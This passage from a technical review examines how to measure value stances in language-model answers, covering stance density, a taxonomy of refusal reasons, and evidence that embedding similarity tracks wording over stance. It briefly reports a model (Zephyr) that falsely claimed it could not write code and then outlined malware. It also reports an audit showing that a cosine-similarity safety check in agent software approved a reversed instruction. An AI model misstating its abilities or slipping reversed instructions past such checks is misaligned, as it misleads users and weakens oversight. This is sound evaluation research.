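- the speaker's own stance, preference or value judgement, even when hedged, as in "I would argue"
- filler, such as transitions and disclaimers

A label counts only if both judges chose it, and sentences on which they differ go into the filler class. With $n_{\text{fact}}$ and $n_{\text{stance}}$ as the numbers of fact and stance sentences, the density is

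$$\text{SCD} = \frac{n_{\text{stance}}}{n_{\text{fact}} + n_{\text{stance}}}$$

This five-sentence answer has two fact sentences, two stance sentences and one filler sentence, so its density is 2/4, or 0.5: "Several countries allow assisted dying. Most require two doctors to agree. I would argue that it should be legal. A dying person's choice deserves respect. There is much more to say on this." Density measures only how much of an answer takes a position, so it would still be 0.5 if "I would argue that it should be legal" became "It must be legal", or if both stance sentences argued the opposite.

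Liu and Ren put 104 questions to eight models in five different wordings. One wording asked what experts generally think, and another asked for the model's personal position. Every model's average density was higher for the personal question than for the expert one, by between 0.09 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.55 (Gemma 3 27B). Asking a model to describe the range of opinions lowered the density about as much as asking for expert opinion. Two models' densities are therefore comparable only if both received the same wording.

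The researchers also compared counts of phrases such as "I think" and "in my view" with counts of phrases such as "research shows". When asked simply "what is your take?", most models used almost no first-person phrases, yet their densities were mostly between 0.27 and 0.48. They took positions without marking them as their own. A tester who relied on "I think" to find or remove opinions would have missed these.

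Stance content density counts a softened view the same as a blunt one. This works for polite hedges, but it hides hedges that express uncertainty or concede a point. A tentative view gets the same label as a certain one, and a concession could fall into any class depending on its wording. For example, "Opponents worry about pressure on patients" would probably count as fact because it reports what others think.

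The accuracy of the labels is also unclear. Liu and Ren had no human labels to check the judges against and kept no record of how often the two judges differed. They told the judges to choose the stance label only when the speaker's view was clearly in the foreground. Heavily hedged views are the most likely to fail that test, so the measure may exclude some of the sentences it was designed to keep.

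### Four kinds of refusal

Refusals vary at least as much as hedges. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short speech in favour of legalising assisted dying. It might say it can't open the file containing the user's notes, which is an inability. It might say it doesn't take sides, which is an abstention. It might say that such a speech could push vulnerable people towards death and that writing it would be wrong, which is a moral judgement of the request. Or it might say it can't argue for either side and then write half the speech, which is a partial answer with a disclaimer.

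The tester learns nothing about the model's values or its view of assisted dying from the unreadable file. An abstention gives no stance on the issue, but it may include a reason that expresses a value, such as the belief that an AI shouldn't try to influence how people vote. The verdict on the request is a value judgement about writing the speech, and a model could refuse to write it and still think that assisted dying should be legal. The tester can compare the arguments in the half-written speech like any others, despite the disclaimer, although arguments written on request aren't necessarily the model's own view.

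Li and colleagues built a taxonomy that separates many of these cases. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, counting reasoning and non-reasoning versions of a model separately, and had a judge model code the 3,200 results in three layers.

The first layer records whether a response provides the requested help, even if it opens with a refusal. A reply that begins with an apology and "I can't help" but then provides the help counts as compliance. By this standard, the models complied fully in 17% of cases, complied partially in 4% and refused in 77%. In the remaining 2%, a provider's safety filter blocked the exchange before the model could reply.

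The second layer records the reason given for a refusal:

| Reason | Typical wording | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | the request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% |
| None | "I can't help with that." | 23% |
| Policy | "My guidelines won't allow me" | 6% |
| Capacity | the model lacks a tool, knowledge or feelings | 1% |

Li and colleagues label a refusal as policy or ethics according to where the model places responsibility. A model that cites guidelines presents the limit as imposed from outside, while one that cites harm presents the judgement as its own. When a refusal contains several reasons, they label it by the reason closest to the words of refusal.

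The third layer covers manner, including apologies, empathy, criticism of the request and offers of other help. Two people coded 100 responses independently and agreed perfectly on the first two layers. The judge model matched their final labels for 95% of actions and about 94% of reasons.

A model's stated reason for refusing may not be the real one. In one of the researchers' coding examples, Zephyr, an older open model, was asked for the code of a malicious program disguised as an app. It replied that it couldn't write code, then outlined how a developer might make such a program. The taxonomy also counts claims to have no opinions or feelings as a lack of capacity. It can therefore put an abstention in the same class as a refusal over a missing file, so a value metric needs a separate category for abstentions.

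GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. Their refusals would get a low similarity score. But a model that says only "I can't help with that" hasn't rejected the ethical reason, so a tester should record the reason as missing instead of recording a disagreement.

Apologies have changed even more. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and those released by early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. Dropping "I'm sorry" from a refusal doesn't change what the model is willing to do.

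### Refusals without hedges

The judge model classified none of the 2,461 refusals as containing a hedge. About 90% were explicit, with wording such as "I won't write that."

This result depends on a narrow definition of a hedge. It had to soften the refusal itself, as in "I may not be able to do it", so doubts expressed elsewhere in the response didn't count. The coding rules also required leaving a feature out when in doubt. The human coders found no hedges in the 77 refusals they checked, so the check couldn't show whether the judge would have recognised one. A second judge model, run on the same small sample, did flag one. Hedged refusals of harmful requests are probably very rare, but the true number may not be zero.

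Even so, the result is evidence against treating hedging and refusal as two degrees of the same cautious style. A metric with a single caution score would rate Answers A and D similarly because both open with "This is a difficult question", even though only A takes a side. It would also rate "No, I won't help with that" as highly cautious, although its wording is not tentative.

All the prompts in this study were harmful, so firm refusals were the expected response. Contested moral and political questions may well produce softer abstentions, but the study has no data on how often.

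### What to ignore, count and report separately

A value metric should count a difference between two answers if it reveals a value judgement, and exclude it if removing it would leave the values in both answers unchanged. Differences in confidence, ability or willingness to answer should be reported separately, because adding them to a disagreement score would make a missing position look like an opposing one.

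| Difference between two answers | What the metric should do |
|---|---|
| Formatting, length, greetings, neutral synonyms | Ignore it |
| Polite hedge, or apology before a refusal | Ignore it |
| Loaded word, or a hint such as "but" | Count it if it persists when the question uses other terms |
| Warmth | Ignore it if it is the same for every user; otherwise report it as regard for the user |
| Low confidence | Report it separately, and say whether the doubt is about facts or values |
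| Conceded counterconsideration | Count it if it shows that something matters to the verdict |
| Inability | Report it as a missing answer |
| Abstention | Report it as no stance, and count any value given as the reason |
| Verdict on the request | Count it as a judgement about the request, not about the original question |
| Partial answer under a disclaimer | Compare what it says, and report what is missing |

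Style and substance can be scored separately even when style matters for its own sake. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asks models to answer as writers from 1831 to 1930 would have. Trained classifiers score how closely the prose resembles writing from the period, while a judge model compares the substance with passages from historical texts. A model that writes convincing Victorian sentences but expresses the wrong opinions for the period scores high on style and low on substance.

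These rules leave some questions of value open in the four answers about assisted dying. A and C reach the same verdict, but only C gives a reason, the right to choose, so it is unclear whether they share values. D abstains without explaining why, so it reveals no value.

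## What similarity scores do when wording and stance conflict

To isolate stance, a metric for comparing answers must be invariant to wording and sensitive to stance. Its score should stay the same when an answer's wording changes but its stance doesn't, and should change when the stance reverses and only the few words that carry the reversal differ.

Write $s(x, y)$ for the score of answers *x* and *y*. Let $x'$ be a rewording of *x* with the same stance, and let $\bar{x}$ be *x* with its stance reversed. For any answer *y* that takes the same side as *x*, the metric should satisfy

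$$s(x', y) = s(x, y) \qquad s(\bar{x}, y) < s(x, y)$$

A metric can be invariant to wording without being sensitive to stance, and vice versa. A metric that returns 0.5 for every pair is perfectly invariant but provides no information about the answers. ROUGE-1 drops slightly when "legal" in Answer A becomes "illegal", but it drops by the same amount when "difficult" becomes "hard".

No real metric will satisfy the equality exactly, so testers often check a ranking instead. They use hard triplets of an original text *a*, a match *p* that expresses the same stance in different words, and a distractor *n* that expresses the opposite stance in nearly the same words. The metric passes if $s(a, p) > s(a, n)$.

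### Two stances in two wordings

An answer can take the same stance as Answer A ("This is a difficult question, but I think assisted dying should be legal") or a different one, and its wording can be similar or different, which gives four kinds of answer to compare with A. The table adds two answers, E and F, and gives each answer's ROUGE-1 score against A.

| | Close to A's wording | Far from A's wording |
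|---|---|---|
| Same stance as A | E: "This is a hard question, but I think assisted dying should be legal." (0.92) | C: "Yes. Terminally ill adults have the right to choose how they die." (0) |
| Opposite stance | B: "This is a difficult question, but I think assisted dying should be illegal." (0.92) | F: "No. Doctors must never help to end their patients' lives." (0) |

A score that measured only stance would be the same across each row and higher in the top row. ROUGE-1 is instead the same down each column, so here it depends only on wording.

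Cells E and B each differ from A by one word, so comparing them tests sensitivity. E and C share a stance, so a gap between their scores is a failure of invariance. C and B put wording and stance in conflict, and together with A they form a hard triplet. Comparing E with F tests nothing, because a metric could get it right by only counting words.

C isn't a pure rewording of A, since it gives a reason that A doesn't. Test sets built from real opinions have the same problem.

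### Hard triplets from real opinions

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested embeddings on hard triplets made from written survey responses and online deliberations. On platforms such as Polis and Remesh, participants write opinions in their own words and vote on other people's. If closeness between embeddings reflected agreement, organisers could use it to group participants or predict how someone would vote on a statement they hadn't seen.

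The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite opinions on subjects such as abortion, campus protests, Brexit and universal basic income, each as a match and as a distractor. This produced 875 hard triplets from 11 datasets. They measured the contrast in wording by Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. In 2,000 further triplets made with the same instructions, the average overlap with the original was 0.12 for matches and 0.70 for distractors.

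They also built natural triplets, in which the original is a participant's own text and the other two texts are statements that the participant rated higher and lower. An encoder (a network that produces embeddings) gets a triplet right if the original has a higher cosine similarity to the match, or to the statement the participant preferred, than to the other text. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

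| Encoder | Correct on hard triplets | Correct on natural triplets |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 48.3% | 65.2% |
| e5-large-v2 | 26.7% | 60.4% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 8.2% | 57.8% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 6.3% | 59.2% |

The low scores reflect errors made systematically by following the wording. BGE-large put the distractor closer than the match in almost 94% of cases. An encoder that followed only the wording would be wrong nearly every time, so Sentence-T5-XL's 48.3%, though close to chance, suggests that stance outweighed wording in about half the triplets.

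GPT-4o probably made some mistakes, such as failing to reverse a stance, but these can't explain the results for BGE-large and all-mpnet-base. An encoder that followed stance perfectly would score 6.3% only if GPT-4o had got more than nine in ten triplets backwards.

Some matches change more than the wording, though. In one triplet, the participant wrote that something should be legal and that "religion has no place in politics if we truly want to be free". The distractor changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". The match says that legislation must stay secular to ensure true freedom, but omits whether the thing should be legal. Sentence-T5-XL gave the distractor a cosine similarity of 0.87 and the match 0.82. The omission could explain part of the match's lower score.

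### Splitting the cosine into stance and nuisance

Blair and colleagues explain these failures with a simple geometric model. They suppose that, on a given topic, a few directions in the embedding space carry stance, and that everything else in a text, including its topic, wording and tone, lies in directions at right angles to those. They call the rest "nuisance" because it doesn't affect whether people agree.

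Each embedding *x* is then the sum of a stance part $x_S$ and a nuisance part $x_T$. The encoder scales every embedding to length 1, so the cosine is simply the dot product. Products of a stance part with a nuisance part are zero, because the two are at right angles, which leaves

$$\cos(a, x) = a_S \cdot x_S + a_T \cdot x_T$$

The margin is the match's cosine minus the distractor's:

$$\cos(a, p) - \cos(a, n) = \underbrace{a_S \cdot (p_S - n_S)}_{\Delta_S} + \underbrace{a_T \cdot (p_T - n_T)}_{\Delta_T}$$

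The encoder ranks the triplet correctly when this sum is positive. In a hard triplet, the stance margin $\Delta_S$ should be positive because the match shares the original's stance. The nuisance margin $\Delta_T$ will usually be negative because the distractor has the original's wording.

The religion triplet shows how this can go wrong. The two cosines below are measured, but the split into parts is invented for illustration.

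| | Stance part | Nuisance part | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Distractor | −0.05 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Margin | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

The stance part of the similarity score is 0.10 higher for the match, but the nuisance part is 0.15 higher for the distractor. The cosine adds the two parts with equal weight, so the encoder ranks the distractor first, even though the embedding contains the information needed for the right answer. Retraining on hard triplets is meant to shrink the nuisance part.

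In practice nobody knows in advance which directions carry stance. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, make a similar split for any social concept that researchers try to measure with embeddings. They show that, in a simple model of how texts arise, training on unlabelled text can't identify the directions for the concept, because other sets of directions that mix the concept with topic and style fit the texts equally well.

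Even a dot product restricted to the stance directions could misjudge agreement. Blair and colleagues assume that people prefer statements close to their own position, as measured by squared distance. Suppose stance lies on a single line, a participant mildly supports a policy at 0.2, and two statements sit at 0.2 and 0.6. The dot products are 0.04 and 0.12, so the stronger statement scores higher, although the milder one matches the participant's position exactly. Such a metric could rate a mildly supportive AI answer as more similar to a firmly supportive one than to another mild one.

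### Negation and other small edits

Other studies change a single word or phrase and measure how far the score moves. The most systematic is *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures* by Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025). They took short descriptions of programming tasks from the website Stack Overflow and used automatic edits to replace words with synonyms, add or remove a negation, or replace words with antonyms. They scored each edited description against its original.

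| Metric | Synonyms | Negation | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, cosine | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large, cosine | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

A good metric would score synonyms high and both kinds of reversal low. Only the judge model comes close. BERTScore rates both reversals above the synonyms, and the two embedding models separate antonyms from synonyms by just 0.06 or 0.07. The embedding models do distinguish topics well, with all-mpnet-base-v2 giving pairs of unrelated descriptions an average score of 0.03.

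BLEU's synonym score is far lower than its negation score, so the synonym edits must have changed more of the text. The pattern may arise partly because the embedding models respond to the size of the edit. Some synonym edits probably also damaged the meaning, since GPT-4o gave them only 0.72.

Replacing the cosine with another distance doesn't solve the problem. For embeddings of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is $2 - 2\cos(u, v)$, so it ranks pairs in the same order. Nikiema and colleagues also tried a Jaccard measure on the embeddings, which lowered the scores of negated, antonym and shuffled texts by 20 to 25%. They count this as an improvement but report the new scores only for texts whose meaning had changed. If the synonym scores fell equally far, the measure is no more sensitive to meaning than before.

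The same thing happens with statements closer to political opinion. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) used all-mpnet-base-v2 to compare "Global warming is real" with three other sentences. The flat denial, "Global warming is a hoax", had the highest similarity score, 0.81. The emphatic agreement, "There is no doubt that global warming is real", scored 0.78, and a sentence saying that there isn't enough evidence for the claim scored 0.72.

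*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example, in which negating a sentence moved its embedding less than emphasising it did. The 44-word sentence, from US federal regulations, states that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98.

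This example uses only one sentence and one encoder. It shows how little one word affects the similarity score of a long sentence, but the negation doesn't fully reverse the stance. Funding that may be available also may not be, so both versions of the sentence can be true.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) reports a larger comparison, which took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity and added a negated version of the first sentence in each pair. For the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", eight of nine encoders rated the negation as more similar than a near-perfect paraphrase, and the ninth gave the two equal scores.

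Over the whole dataset, the result depended on how similar people had rated the paired sentences. The negation scored higher than the second sentence 99% of the time when the pair was rated dissimilar, and 52% of the time when it was rated roughly equivalent. When the pair was rated nearly or fully equivalent, the second sentence scored higher 77% of the time. The polar bear example is therefore worse than typical, and encoders often score a close paraphrase higher than a negation.

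Newer and larger encoders haven't removed the problem. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether encoders rank a correct statement about how concepts relate above a very similar statement that contradicts it. The best encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, did so 57% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter version did no better (56%), and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B reached only 14%. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) found that 39.7% of the arguments the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model returned in a search task had the wrong stance, even though the query specified which side to find.

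Embedding models can also fail when a text is reworded without reversing its meaning. *PTEB* (2025) paraphrases the texts in standard embedding benchmarks and reruns the benchmarks. Average performance fell on 18 of 20 datasets. Some of that drop may come from poor paraphrases, especially in languages such as Hausa, where human raters judged only 70% of the pairs they checked to be similar enough.

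### Holding the wording constant

Hard triplets show that wording outweighs stance when the two conflict, but they don't show whether an encoder has some information about stance or none. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) separates these possibilities by filling all four cells of the two-by-two design.

Frias audited a common safety check in software for AI agents. The check compares two instructions by cosine similarity and treats them as equivalent if the score is above a cutoff. He used 20 short instructions and statements, each with four variants, one for each combination of same or opposite decision and close or distant wording. This made 80 pairs. He tested nine encoder set-ups on two tasks, which gave 18 sets of results.

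When he compared only close opposites with distant agreements, as in a hard triplet, the AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 sets, so every opposite scored higher than every agreement. In the other five sets it was at most 0.04.

When he compared pairs with similar amounts of shared wording, the same encoders had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.815, where 0.5 is chance. Some were no better than guessing, including the one in the software he was auditing. Others detected the decision. One BGE encoder separated reversals from closely worded paraphrases with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.79 on the two tasks. Another BGE encoder got only 6.3% of the hard triplets right. An encoder can apparently be fairly sensitive to stance and still fail almost every time wording and stance conflict.

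No single cosine cutoff works well for both closely and distantly worded pairs. The best cutoffs for the two groups differed by a median of 0.26. If 0.90 worked for answers written in the same style, the best cutoff for answers in different styles might be nearer 0.64. A tester who uses one cutoff for all pairs will mistake some reversals for agreement, some agreements for disagreement, or both.

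Frias's test had only ten pairs per cell for each task, one annotator supplied the labels, and the texts weren't opinions. The exact AUCs could easily change with more data, but the difference between the two ways of comparing the same texts is much larger than that uncertainty.

### Are these conflicts artificial?

People who disagree about assisted dying don't normally write the same sentence with one word changed. If similarly worded answers usually take the same stance, a metric could fail every hard triplet and still work well on real answers.

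Opposite answers with nearly identical wording also occur outside laboratories. *ArguAgent* (2026), a system that groups school students for discussion, abandoned an attempt to sort answers to a science question by their embeddings because "Objects DO change shape" and "Objects DON'T change shape" came out as highly similar. It used a language model to identify the students' positions instead.

Such pairs are also to be expected because a statement can often be reversed by changing one word, while expressing agreement in one's own words changes most of the text. In Frias's material, natural reversals had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. One of the reversals he tested on the working safety check changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug". Its cosine with the original was 0.96, above the 0.60 cutoff, so the check approved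 it.

Evidence still supports the objection. Blair and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between what participants wrote and the statements they voted on, then divided these pairs into five equal groups by similarity. Approval rose steadily from the least similar group to the most similar, by roughly 15 to 20 percentage points for each of four encoders. In three surveys where people rated statements from 0 to 6, the rank correlation between the ratings and sentence-T5-XL's cosine was between 0.25 and 0.44, where 1 would mean an identical order.

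So the cosine does predict agreement on natural data, but it may not measure stance, because people who share a view often share vocabulary too. Supporters of assisted dying might write more about "choice" and "dignity", and opponents more about "pressure" and "the vulnerable". A metric that only matched those words would predict approval without representing anyone's position.

The cosine margin combines a stance part and a nuisance part, and the score doesn't show how much each contributes. If a participant's preferred statement beats the other by 0.15, the stance part might contribute 0.10 and the nuisance part 0.05, or the nuisance part might contribute all 0.15. Both cases produce the same score and the same correct ranking, so more votes of the same kind won't distinguish them. A tester has to change the wording while holding stance fixed, or the reverse, as the two-by-two design does.

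Blair and colleagues conclude from the hard triplets that the cosine's success on natural data comes "almost entirely" from nuisance, which goes somewhat further than their evidence. Their triplets make the contrast in wording extreme. A stance component too weak to overcome that contrast might still help when real statements differ less in wording. Frias's results with matched wording suggest that some encoders have such a component, but how much it contributes to the 58 to 65% accuracy on natural triplets is unknown.

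For some purposes, it doesn't matter why similarity scores correlate with stance. A deliberation platform that wants to show participants statements they will probably like can use any signal that beats chance, and a wrong guess does little harm. A researcher with thousands of comments might use cosine similarity to decide which ones to read first. Both uses depend on wording and stance being linked in future texts as they were in past ones.

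The strength of that link varies a lot. Sentence-T5-XL ranked natural triplets correctly 81% of the time in one survey on abortion, but only 55.5% in a discussion of Canadian electoral reform. Anyone relying on the cosine should therefore first check it against a labelled sample from the same topic and kind of writer.

Averages are also more reliable than single pairs. If approval were 50% in the least similar fifth, a rise of 20 points would still leave 30% of votes in the most similar fifth as disapprovals. A high cosine between two answers is therefore weak evidence that they agree, and weaker still if both came from a model that opens every answer on the subject in the same way.

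## What similarity scores track in real model answers

If a model opens every answer the same way, its answers might score as similar even when they disagree. That depends on which features of an answer affect its embedding. Hard triplets can't show which features matter in ordinary answers, because researchers write them so that wording and stance conflict. Ordinary answers to one question differ in ideas, length, layout and tone at once, and a high score could come from similarity in any of these or from the shared question.

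### People's ratings of meaning and form

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge what answers say separately from how they say it. They took 90 pairs of answers from Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request, and the pairs covered a wide range of embedding similarity. The researchers edited some answers to vary the headings, bullet points, and stock openings and closings.

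Three people rated each pair from 1 (as different as two answers to the question could be) to 5 (nearly identical). They rated overall similarity first. A day later they rated the same pairs for meaning and for form, which covered layout, sentence construction and register.

The researchers then compared these ratings with automatic scores. One was the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two complete answers, computed with the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Another used the same encoder to match sentences, as BERTScore matches tokens. The table also includes ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two answers share in the same order. The figures in the table are rank correlations.

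| Score | Correlation with meaning | Correlation with form |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.417 | 0.140 (not significant) |
| Sentence matching | 0.606 | 0.263 |
| BLEU | 0.538 | 0.325 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.525 | 0.260 |
| Same use of lists | 0.161 | 0.590 |
| Similar length | 0.217 | 0.412 |

The whole-answer embedding tracks meaning to some extent, but in this sample it did no better than counting shared words. With only 90 pairs, the order of the scores is uncertain, and the 95% interval for the embedding (0.220 to 0.586) overlaps the one for sentence matching (0.462 to 0.722). Agreement between raters was 0.61 for form but only 0.33 for meaning, and this noise in the ratings lowers every correlation with meaning.

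One pair of answers explained linear graphs, which in mathematics are points joined in a single line. The first answer correctly gave the two end points one connection each. The second gave every point two connections, which describes a ring and contradicts its own example. The pair had a cosine similarity of 0.852, and the raters gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 for form.

Meaning and form are hard to separate even with human ratings. Qiu and colleagues also tried StyleDistance, an encoder trained to capture writing style, and it correlated with the meaning ratings about as well as the general-purpose encoder did (0.415). Real answers with similar meanings tend to be written similarly, so a score's correlation with meaning doesn't prove that it measures meaning.

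Form also affected the ratings of overall similarity. Its correlation with them was 0.326 after controlling for meaning, while the correlation for meaning was 0.714 after controlling for form. A tester who validates a metric against people's overall impressions is therefore partly rewarding sensitivity to form.

### Short factual answers and everyday requests

Wu and colleagues collected far more ratings in their study of consistency. Their 2,976 participants each rated five pairs of answers for similarity in meaning on a six-point scale. Half of the 100 prompts were questions about a short story from CoQA, a dataset that consistency researchers often use. The other half were real requests to chatbots. The prompts were split among three small open models, whose answers made 2,938 distinct pairs.

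Over all the pairs, the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model from 2018, correlated best with human judgments, at 0.75, compared with 0.74 for BLEU. For two of the three models, both metrics correlated much less with human judgments on the real requests.

| Model | BLEU, story questions | BLEU, real requests | Sentence encoder, story questions | Sentence encoder, real requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
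| Gemma | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Llama | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Mistral | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Wu and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, though they speculate that researchers have concentrated too much on artificial test sets. Answer length might be part of the cause. Gemma's and Llama's answers averaged about 19 tokens on the story questions and 37 and 46 tokens, respectively, on the real requests. Mistral wrote longer answers to both kinds of prompt, and its correlations were low on both. Its story answers averaged 49 tokens, more than the other two models' answers to real requests. Any metric can detect whether two short answers to "Where did the cat sleep?" name the same place, but longer answers can agree on some points and differ on the rest.

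This is only a guess based on three models, each answering 33 or 34 prompts. If it is right, the metrics will do even worse on contested moral questions, where answers often run to several paragraphs.

### Which features move the embedding score

To find out what the embedding responds to, Qiu and colleagues compared it with other measures of similarity on 500 pairs of answers.

| Feature that two answers share | Correlation with embedding similarity |
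|---|---|
| Closely matching sentences | 0.646 |
| Wording (BLEU) | 0.633 |
| Mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech | 0.535 |
| Mix of emotions | 0.323 |
| Use of lists | 0.139 |
| Stock closing, such as "I hope this helps" | 0.108 |
| Length | 0.075 |
| Use of headings | −0.020 |
| Stock opening, such as "Great question!" | −0.036 |

Layout and length barely affect similarity scores. Two other encoders gave much the same results, so this isn't specific to Qwen's model. Testers probably don't need to worry that bullet points are inflating cosine similarity, at least with encoders like these.

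Similarity in emotional tone correlates moderately with the similarity scores. A classifier scored each answer on 28 categories, such as joy and anger, and the study compared the two answers' profiles. But this measure of tone also had a correlation of 0.363 with people's ratings of meaning. Two poems about a dead friend will both be sad because of their subject, so an encoder that followed only content would still give them similar embeddings. The study doesn't separate the effect of tone from the effect of content.

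The correlations also mix variation between requests with variation among answers to the same request. The 500 pairs came from 50 requests, ten from each. Some requests leave little room for variety, so their answers will resemble one another in wording, grammar and mood all at once. Part of the 0.323 correlation may therefore come from differences between requests, and a tester comparing answers to a single question wouldn't see that part.

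One training experiment suggests that length can affect similarity scores when a model is rewarded for making its answers differ. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for high-quality answers with a large average cosine distance from its other answers to the same prompt. The average distance roughly doubled, from 0.12 to 0.26, and the model began to give terse answers. When asked to describe a time traveller's first impression of a new era, it wrote a single line, where the original model had written a paragraph. Brevity may have increased the distance between the embeddings, but the answers probably differed in content as well.

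### Why a similarity score needs a baseline

The question itself affects similarity scores more than any of these features. This was clearest in the dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind", the convergence between models that Jiang and colleagues reported. They treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8.

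To show that 0.8 was high, Jiang and colleagues compared it with the scores of paired answers to different prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* repeats this comparison and finds a median cosine of about 0.11, with only one pair in 2,000 above 0.8. But a pair of answers to different prompts might be a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same question would be more alike than that, even if they shared no ideas.

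The critics wanted a harder comparison, between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. For "Write a metaphor involving time", one answer might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. The critics used answers from 43 of the original models and identified different ideas in two ways. On 50 prompts, they grouped the answers by their embeddings and took pairs from different groups. On 15 prompts, a language model read 100 answers per prompt and labelled the main idea of each, without using embeddings.

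| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | under 1% | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (by embedding group) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (by label) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, all pairs, in the original study | – | 81% | 61% |

Answers to the same prompt typically score about 0.7, even when their ideas differ, compared with 0.11 for answers to different prompts. A researcher who sees a score of 0.75 and knows only the 0.11 baseline will think the models have converged, but two answers to the same prompt could easily score that high even if one were about a river and the other about a thief.

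Part of the original effect remains. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, about 1.9 times the rate for pairs from different embedding groups (32%) and 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different labels (20%). The labels are the better guide to ideas because the groups come from the same embeddings that produce the score, but the labels cover fewer prompts. Neither method settles how finely to divide ideas, and the baseline rises if "time is a river" and "time is a stream" count as different.

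The critics agree that the models repeat themselves. Of the 2,150 metaphors about time in the original study, 90.2% used a river. But the critics don't accept that a high cosine similarity means two answers share an idea. For a typical prompt, a pair of answers with the same idea had a higher cosine similarity than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time.

The baseline also depends on the prompt. With the labels, the typical score for different ideas ranged from 0.33 on one prompt to 0.81 on another. A cosine of 0.75 would be far above typical on the first prompt but below typical on the second, so a single cutoff for all the questions will be wrong for many of them.

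Nobody knows how similar people's answers to these prompts would be. People have long compared time to a river, so models that do it may be imitating us. The critics tried to collect human answers to three prompts but discarded the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

A similarity score can be nearly meaningless without a baseline. Krishnappa and colleagues compared four models' answers with summaries of what Reddit users had written, and found an average cosine above 0.99 for each model, although fewer than 8% of single words matched by BLEU's measure. They concluded that the models had kept the meaning and changed the words, but their entailment model classified 86 to 90% of the pairs as neutral. They had also made the embeddings by averaging a network's raw output, which Reimers and Gurevych had found to work badly. Before reading 0.99 as agreement,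 a tester would want to score each answer against the summary for a different question. If those pairs also scored 0.98, the original result would be very weak evidence of agreement.

### Normalising for the distance between models

Qiu and colleagues put a baseline into the score itself. They collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 requests, and calculated three average distances, where distance is 1 minus the cosine:

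- *W*, within one model, between its answers to the same request
- *B*, between different models' answers to the same request
- *R*, between answers drawn at random from all models and requests

The normalised similarity between models is then

$$N = \frac{R - B}{R - W}$$

*N* is 1 when two models' answers are as close as one model's repeated answers, and 0 when they are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings, the distances were 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs. *N* is therefore (0.895 − 0.176)/(0.895 − 0.101), or 0.905 using the unrounded distances. This was the highest of the 25 measures in the study, compared with 0.341 for BLEU and 0.115 for stock openings. The researchers interpret this as models saying similar things in different words.

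That is plausible, but the formula favours any measure that responds strongly to topic. Random pairs mostly answer different requests, so their average distance is high, which makes both differences in the fraction large whatever the models do. Although *N* was 0.905, the raw distance between answers from different models was 74% greater than between answers from one model. Suppose the baseline were instead pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, with an invented average distance of 0.25. *N* would then be 0.074/0.149, or about 0.50. Qiu and colleagues use *N* only to rank the measures, and use raw distances to study change over time.

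Whether models appear to be growing more alike can depend on the metric. Between 2024 and 2026, the distance between models from five open-weight families fell by 10.0% when measured with whole-answer embeddings, but rose by 9.6% when measured by sentence matching on the same answers.

### Tone, hedges and disclaimers

There is strong evidence that a shared question confounds similarity scores, weak evidence that formatting does, and something in between for tone. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* found that when the prompts differed, two answers from the same model had a median cosine similarity of 0.111, compared with 0.109 for two answers from different models. A model's general style therefore adds almost nothing to similarity by itself. It might still add something when two answers share a topic, but the paper says this can't be determined without human answers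 for comparison.

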